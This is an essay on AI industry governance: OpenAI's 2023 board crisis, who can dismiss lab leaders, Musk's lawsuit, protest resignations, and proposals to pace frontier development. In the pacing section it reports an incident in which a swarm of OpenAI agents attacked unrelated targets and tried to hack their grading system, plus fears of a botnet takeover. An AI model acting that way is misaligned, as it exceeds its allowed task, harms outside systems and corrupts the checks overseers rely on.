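A refusal can also change what the next company is willing to risk. In her dissent, Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same national security label. If the appeals court's ruling stands, the next chief executive to receive such a demand will know what happened to Anthropic when it refused, and may accept even if they share Amodei's convictions.

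## Can boards, owners, courts or staff overrule a leader?

A majority of directors can normally replace a chief executive at any time, so Anthropic's board could have dismissed Amodei for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but it kept him. OpenAI's board is the only one at a frontier developer to have openly dismissed its leader against his will. It did so in November 2023 and took him back within five days.

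### OpenAI's five days without Altman

At that time a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its six directors answered to no shareholders. Any four of them could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no vote, and it learned of the decision just before the public did.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to remove Altman. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Their announcement gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Murati became interim chief executive.

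Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

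The directors gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, though at first without a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board.

The old directors explained the dismissal much later. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She said Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. In October 2025 Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Much of the material in the memo came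 from Murati. Sutskever also testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal. When the case went to trial in 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*.

This evidence makes the decision look better founded than the announcement did, but it comes largely from people who lost the dispute, and some of Sutskever's evidence was second-hand. How much safety concerns contributed to the dismissal is still unclear. Gioino writes that the board reportedly acted partly over safety concerns. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, blamed a loss of trust. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that the directors had acted within their discretion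 but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. Trust and safety are also hard to separate here, because directors cannot judge whether a model is safe to release if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them.

### Why the board's authority failed

The directors could choose OpenAI's chief executive but could not make anyone work for that person. Most of the company's value lay in its researchers and its models. Microsoft already supplied the computing power and held a licence to the technology, so it could have rebuilt much of OpenAI by hiring its staff. The directors would still have had legal control of OpenAI, but the company would have had almost no employees.

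Microsoft's offer also made it much easier for employees to act together. An employee who resigns alone gives up their shares and changes very little, but one who stays when nearly everyone else is leaving holds shares in a company with almost no staff. Once several hundred people had signed the letter, signing was the safer choice even for employees with no strong view of Altman. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how many employees thought the directors were wrong about Altman.

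The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They had no successor whom the staff would accept, and they gave employees no evidence that might have outweighed their loyalty and financial interests. A board with a better case and a willing replacement might have held out longer. Without Microsoft's offer, employees would have needed more than a weekend to find jobs at several companies.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think the problem goes beyond these mistakes. Their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, is described by Gioino. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could override it to protect the ice cream brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli licensee. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits,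 and seven US states sold pension fund holdings in the company. In 2022 Unilever overruled the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

Fried argues that OpenAI's directors likewise achieved the opposite of their aims. Altman stayed, the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats, and leading safety researchers later left. The comparison is useful, but Gioino counts only three companies that have ever let guardians of a mission override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two cases also went wrong differently. Unilever used its power as owner, whereas OpenAI's investors had no such power and its employees forced the board to back down.

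### Who can dismiss the leaders now?

| Developer | Who can dismiss the leader | Has anyone used the power against the leader? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Yes, in 2023 under the old structure, but reversed within five days |
| Anthropic | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven members | No |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai | Not openly; Hassabis reportedly stepped back willingly in August 2026 |
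| Meta | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace with his own votes | No |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's board, which Musk can replace with his own votes | No |

OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally still has the final say. It appoints the operating company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions related to safety. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so few people can overrule a decision they did not help to make. Fried told Gioino that these directors are not "really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He said that Altman had selected the current board, so he does not expect trouble soon, but he worries that decades from now their successors may get on less well with the company's management.

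The committee's safety veto could be more useful than the power to dismiss Altman. Blocking one release is less likely to set off a mass departure, because employees would keep the same leader. If Altman and the committee disagreed about a very valuable model, though, he could still appeal to staff and investors, as his supporters did in 2023.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and a general shareholder vote elects the other three, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The founders' special share gives them a majority of that vote, so they can fill the three seats without the public shareholders' support. The Trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei if they voted together, even if the other three were opposed.

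In practice the Trust has rarely had four directors. It gained its seats in stages, under milestones based on time and on how much money the company had raised. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given Trust-appointed directors a majority. One of the other three, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, which ended the majority after a matter of weeks and left the board split three to three. The Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post, described the board before the flotation.

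Under the charter in force that autumn, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, which he presumably would in a vote on his own job. The Trust's fourth seat is also less secure than the others because one of the four, Zinner notes, needs an additional approval.

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four who held seats in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance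 rather than for AI safety. Trustees with these backgrounds are well placed to notice a reckless chief executive but may find it harder to tell whether a particular model is dangerous. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management.

The founders' share belongs to a company with seven members, and Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, explains that any four of them decide how it votes. Amodei therefore needs three allies to direct its vote, one of whom is likely to be his sister Daniela, who chairs the board. Four founders who had lost confidence in him could combine with the Trust to replace him. If no majority of the founders can agree, the share generally votes in line with the public shareholders. It lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained members for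 90 days.

A dispute between the Trust and a united group of founders would be very different. In June, before the flotation, Fried said Anthropic's arrangement was better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the Trust and remove its directors. He expected the trustees to back off before investors went that far. The charter that loops examined had no such provision, so loops concluded that the provision must be in the Trust's own agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the Trust had published.

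The flotation changed who would be likely to overrule the Trust. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Anthropic also created a class of shares for employees other than the founders, which gives them no profits and a vote on only a few matters. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, trustees who wanted to dismiss Amodei would have to worry mainly about opposition from his colleagues. Similar opposition defeated OpenAI's board, but Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote as well as the option of leaving.

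Large suppliers may have influence without votes, as Microsoft did in 2023. After the flotation, Anthropic could receive another $10 billion of financing from Google, subject to conditions, and up to $2.5 billion from the chipmaker AMD, tied to the delivery and deployment of AMD's chips. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year to September 2027. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used its contracts to pressure the company. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the flotation and the private share sale alongside it, so it does not urgently need anyone's permission to spend.

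Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects leaders more than it threatens them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's bid for Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, so the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right owner. In Delaware, only shareholders who own enough shares can sue to enforce the balance between profit and public purpose, so fearing an AI accident does not give someone that right.

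### Google, Meta and SpaceX

At Google DeepMind, Pichai can replace Kavukcuoglu just as any chief executive can replace a division head, and the lab has no trust or foundation of its own that could object.

Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's votes, according to Webull, and Musk holds a larger majority at SpaceX. A director who voted to dismiss either of them could expect to lose their seat at the next board election. Neither board has tried to dismiss its leader since he took voting control.

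Shareholders without enough votes to overrule a leader can still sell their shares. Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022, while Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual reality. He responded by cutting more than 20,000 jobs over the following months, but he kept spending on virtual reality, the project investors disliked most. Investors would probably have even less effect on his AI spending, because Meta's rivals are spending heavily too.

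### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to use the courts to remove OpenAI's leaders. He had given the non-profit $38 million in its first years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a business without his knowledge. His claims included unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, the misuse of assets given for a public purpose. According to Capital Brief, he asked the court to remove both men, undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and award more than $180 billion in damages. The Decoder (2026) put the damages he sought at $134 billion.

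The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reported that Brockman acknowledged he had agreed with OpenAI's original promise to benefit humanity free from the need to make money. He also acknowledged that his stake in the for-profit business might be worth more than $20 billion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

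Musk was an awkward plaintiff because he ran a for-profit competitor that would have gained if OpenAI had broken up. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that many people probably did not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands either. She also stopped him from testifying further about human extinction, which she considered outside the scope of the case.

On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They found that he had known of the conduct he complained about as far back as 2021, but he did not sue until 2024, after the three-year limit had passed. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested that an appeal would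 be difficult because when Musk knew enough to sue was a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

The verdict did not settle whether a founding mission binds a company's leaders. Daily Journal reported that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached the charitable trust claim. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. No court has decided whether that comparison is fair. Even if Musk wins his appeal, he will probably have to argue the main question again.

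The time limit for suing makes missions harder to enforce. OpenAI, for example, moved away from its original form in several steps between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sues at the first step may have little harm to show, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the harm is obvious.

State attorneys general, who supervise charities, have had more effect than Musk. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They also required the Foundation to focus on safety and security. This is one of the few cases where an outside authority changed a decision that a frontier developer's leader had already announced, though Altman kept his job. The agreement may not last, as Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify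 it if the company's structure makes it hard to go public at a good price.

### Did Google DeepMind change direction with its leader?

Hassabis's handover to Kavukcuoglu can be used to test whether a leader's views shape a lab's priorities. OpenAI's crisis cannot, because its new leader did not stay. If Hassabis's views had kept Google DeepMind focused on science, its priorities should have moved towards products after August 2026.

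Most of that movement, including the tighter publication rules and the reassignment of AlphaFold's authors, happened while Hassabis was still in charge. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that he had been passing responsibility for Gemini to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year and that nobody had pushed him out. They said he had found too little satisfaction in being a technology executive instead of a scientist. Hassabis wrote to staff that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while".

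On this account, Google changed what it wanted from the laboratory, and the laboratory's founder then lost interest in running it. The new priorities helped cause the change of leader, so they should not be credited to Kavukcuoglu.

Google had other reasons to want a change, including the "stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout" cited in the headline of Nolan (2026). An updated flagship Gemini model planned for June was still unreleased in August, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026), and Albergotti put Google's models about six months behind the best at coding. Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the day of the announcement, but Jeff Dean's departure also became public that afternoon, so the fall does not show how much investors valued Hassabis.

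The clearest change since August is in model releases. One Google executive told Albergotti that the new arrangement should speed up development, and Pichai and Hassabis promised progress on new models. Google then released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, first on its overall index in late October, when only selected users had access to it.

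Quicker decisions by Kavukcuoglu could explain the faster schedule. But Hassabis had already mentioned progress on Gemini 4 in his farewell message, and Kavukcuoglu had been running much of that work before he had the title. Hassabis's laboratory had probably planned some of the autumn's releases for the summer. If Google keeps up the pace with models it began developing after August, the case for Kavukcuoglu's influence will be stronger.

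Google still prioritizes Gemini, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis announced any return to freer publication. Hassabis remains the laboratory's chair and advises Kavukcuoglu, who worked with him for 13 years. Because the two are so close, the handover is poor evidence of what an outsider would do. It may have changed Hassabis's work more than the laboratory's, since he now has time for Isomorphic Labs and for public debate about AGI.

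Such episodes can reveal little, as an even shorter absence at Nvidia shows. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks later, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Huang owns only a few percent of Nvidia, so he could not have voted himself back in. Like Altman, he returned because others with power wanted him there. His return is evidence of how much the board valued him. But Nvidia plans its chips years ahead, and nobody could have changed their direction in that time, so the episode provides almost no evidence of what Nvidia would do under someone else.

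### Resigning in protest

In 2023, OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision in support of their leader. But employees who want to slow a leader down have had less success.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. He had considered Anthropic the more cautious company, but he wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

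Coxon was probably less influential than the timing suggests. In June, Anthropic had already called for development to slow or pause, and in late July Altman had said that developers might need to hold back voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI research. Coxon may have led Amodei to make his statement sooner or more forcefully, but Amodei was already moving toward that position.

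By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, urged others to resign too, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

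There are good reasons to take this advice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company that loses enough of them will build its next model more slowly. The public can also learn things from a resignation that it may not learn from the company's statements, because the person has given up a very well-paid job to say them. A cautious employee who stays may improve a safety report and the company's reputation without affecting the release that the report describes.

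But a single departure does little harm to a company that is hiring as fast as Anthropic. Departures also change who is left to argue. Suppose a committee of nine decides by majority whether to delay a release, and five members favour delay. If one of the five resigns in protest and the company appoints somebody who favours release, there is now a majority for release, and the resignation has led to the outcome that the member opposed.

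This argument depends on how much power the committee has. If the chief executive can ignore its vote, the fifth member loses nothing by leaving and may do more good by speaking publicly. OpenAI's record in the autumn of 2026 supports both views. People inside the company who were willing to report bad results made it easier to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Yet Robinson, who knew those reports as well as anyone, concluded at about the same time that he should leave.

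Whether an employee should stay or leave therefore depends a great deal on the job. Someone who can stop a release, or who would be the only person to notice a fault, gives up influence by leaving. A researcher whose work mainly makes models more capable has less reason to stay, unless the likely replacement would do the same work with less care. Coxon trained models, so his leaving reduced the caution in Anthropic's decisions less than a safety reviewer's leaving would have.

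Employees have more power before they resign than afterwards, because the company can still give them what they want. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together, they named their demands and had another employer ready to hire them, and they did not have to go. The open letter against Google's Pentagon deal failed, but Google's leaders knew that signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a job.

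Nobody has yet organised a similar threat over safety at a frontier developer. Organising one would be harder than in 2023, when employees could protect the value of their shares by signing. Anthropic is now a listed company, and many of its employees own shares that would probably lose value as soon as investors believed the threat.

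## Can rival leaders agree to slow down?

If leaders who wanted to slow down could agree to do it together, they would not have to wait for pressure from their staff. An agreement would also remove their usual reason for refusing, the fear of losing ground to rivals. In September 2026 several leaders said publicly that AI development should slow. Twelve weeks later nothing legally limited any company's speed, and only one of the main events had delayed a model.

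| Date (2026) | Who | What they did | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei, with support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Called for slower development | None directly, though Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators |
| 29 September | Six companies and President Trump | Signed a safety accord | None |
| November | OpenAI's chief scientist, then Altman and Brockman | Proposed shared limits on capability | None so far |
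| 30 November | Amodei | Announced a training delay and a waiting period at Anthropic | One model starts training at least six weeks late |

### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI to build the next generation of AI. He said this had made AI advance much faster since about the summer, and he feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, where a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

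Amodei wanted companies to pace their development and outsiders to verify that they did, but he did not ask for a halt. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could barely deceive anyone or act on their own, which left researchers little to study. Current models show plenty of what can go wrong, and he believes that one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

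The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished product and how the company trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The later steps depend on the evaluators, because a company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have done the same.

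Amodei thought governments could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

### How far the others agreed

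Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct" but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026).

Only Altman made a specific promise, and it covered only the first step. Evaluators can warn that a company is moving too fast but cannot slow it down. Musk, who has the firmest control over his company of the three, made no commitment on its behalf. Hassabis had stopped running Google DeepMind day to day five weeks earlier, so even a detailed endorsement from him would not have committed Google.

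Agreeing that everyone should slow down commits a leader to very little, especially when nobody has settled the terms. The statements may still have been useful, since some companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back only if they expect their rivals to. But other leaders learned almost nothing from them about whether OpenAI or SpaceXAI would really slow down.

### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Brockman for OpenAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All five Western frontier developers therefore took part. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

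1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

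With several layers of control, an auditor or a director may catch a fault that the engineers missed. But none of the layers limits how fast a company develops AI. It could double its spending on capability research, release a new model every month and still comply, provided its controls worked.

There is also no penalty for ignoring the accord. Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work on safety standards, and left open the possibility of making the measures law. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the job as complete.

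The layers also depend on people with the power to object. A board committee at SpaceX or Meta would oversee a leader who can replace its members. The internal team can help only if executives listen to it. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

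The third layer is the most useful for pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) counted the accord as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. However, a company could satisfy the accord by having an auditor check its controls once a year, and that auditor would see much less than an embedded evaluator.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts are especially strict about agreements to raise prices or limit output, and usually rule them illegal without considering the companies' reasons. Suppose two developers each plan to release a better model in March, then agree to wait until September. Their customers pay for the older models for six more months, and neither company loses business to the other. A court could treat this agreement as a cartel, even if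 both leaders were thinking only of safety.

Safety is also a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics barred members from competing on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry could not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition was harmful.

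Chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit over pacing on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

The subscribers will need to show that an agreement existed. Competitors may lawfully do the same thing at the same time if each decides independently, and a few executives praising another's essay is weak evidence of an agreement. Records of private talks about release dates would be much stronger evidence. The lawsuit therefore gives company lawyers a good reason to keep the leaders from having the talks that a joint slowdown would require.

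Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

Both can be right because they were talking about different actions. A company can test for longer, give evaluators access or withhold a model without consulting anyone, as OpenAI did in August and September. Agreed limits on speed, the second step of Amodei's plan, are much harder to defend without legal protection.

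For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about a formal antitrust exemption. Most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An exemption passed by Congress could protect companies from private lawsuits as well as from the government, but companies might use it to shelter deals that had little to do with safety. Regulators could instead issue guidance on which kinds of cooperation they did not intend to challenge, but it would not bind the courts, so subscribers could still sue. Companies might accept that risk to share test results or incident reports, but few lawyers would advise them to accept it for an agreement to slow development.

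### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model without waiting for an agreement. On 30 November Amodei announced that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. His main reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

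As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to make later models more capable. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought these other steps made the announcement more than a delay, and pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety.

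Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, using its model of AI progress, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

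The two views are compatible, since a delay can hurt one company badly without changing much for everyone else. Anthropic's rivals keep training. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research with help from existing models, so the postponed run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November, which makes up for much of the lost time.

The 14-day wait looks less dramatic but would slow development more. According to Lifland, keeping it up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait is more effective because each new model helps build the next, so every wait holds back the following model a little, and the delays add up.

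These forecasts are very uncertain, and they assume the wait continues. Anthropic could end its experiment at any time. It also decides which models "advance the frontier", so it could avoid waiting by making several small improvements instead of one large one.

The announcement shows that a chief executive can give up part of a company's lead for the sake of safety without a rival's consent. Anthropic could afford to do so better than most after its flotation. Even so, the best available estimate is that the pretraining delay gave the rest of the world less than a week of extra time.

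### OpenAI's proposed limits

A joint limit needs a measure that every company can use. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and Brockman took up the idea of limits on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they supported building smarter AI but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

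Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would individually commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. It would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Making the commitments individually may reduce the antitrust risk, but if several companies adopted identical limits after discussing them in public, a plaintiff could still argue that they had agreed to do so.

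To measure perplexity, researchers give a model a passage and record the probability it assigns to each word that comes next. If those probabilities are 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is their geometric mean, 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, so here it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. The natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 1.39, is the model's "loss". Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

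Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure because it reflects the improvements developers keep making in how much they get from the same chips. With a cap on chips alone, those improvements would let capability keep rising. An evaluator at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

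Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped to discover the scaling laws, objects to using loss as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

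All three follow from developers measuring perplexity after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A company that had reached the limit could stop pretraining and use its computing power for reinforcement learning instead, which would make the model more capable without changing its official score.

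A company could game a limit based on perplexity by changing how its model divides text. Models read text in pieces that may be shorter than a word, and developers choose the pieces. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 250. One divides the passage into 100 pieces, for an average loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2. The other divides it into 125 pieces, for an average loss of 2.0 and a perplexity of 7.4. A company near the limit would prefer the first method, which makes its model look weaker. Measuring loss per character on the same text would fix this problem, but a company could still choose text that its model predicts badly.

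Kaplan offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures on 4 December. Pachocki had acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic reciprocated within weeks, without a contract or a waiver. Companies can evidently match each other's openness, at least when they give up only some secrecy.

### Does pacing protect the companies in front?

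In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company benefits if a slowdown keeps its rivals behind it, and smaller developers may struggle to afford compulsory tests and resident evaluators.

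Whether slowing down would protect the leading companies depends on the rule. If every company had to improve at the same rate, their ranking would stay the same. A fixed limit on capability would help the followers, who could catch up while the leader waited at the limit. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would also mainly burden the leader. Exempting developers below a certain size would spare small companies most of the cost of testing.

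Some of Amodei's legislative requests are also odd for a company seeking protection. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to shield AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports him on both points but criticizes his strategy on other grounds.

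Amodei argues that the "race to the top" works best if Anthropic is in front, but concedes that being in front also speeds up the field. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies soon take an interest in the practices. He concedes that Anthropic could also have some of this influence from second place. Mowshowitz thinks racing for the lead isn't worth it for that reason, and because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice because they want the job.

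Anthropic gave up only part of its lead by delaying six weeks, so the delay does not settle this disagreement. Mowshowitz's case would be much stronger if Anthropic let a rival stay ahead for a year and other companies still copied Anthropic's practices.

### Rivals in China

Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He also believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. American companies would lose their lead if they took all that time, unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

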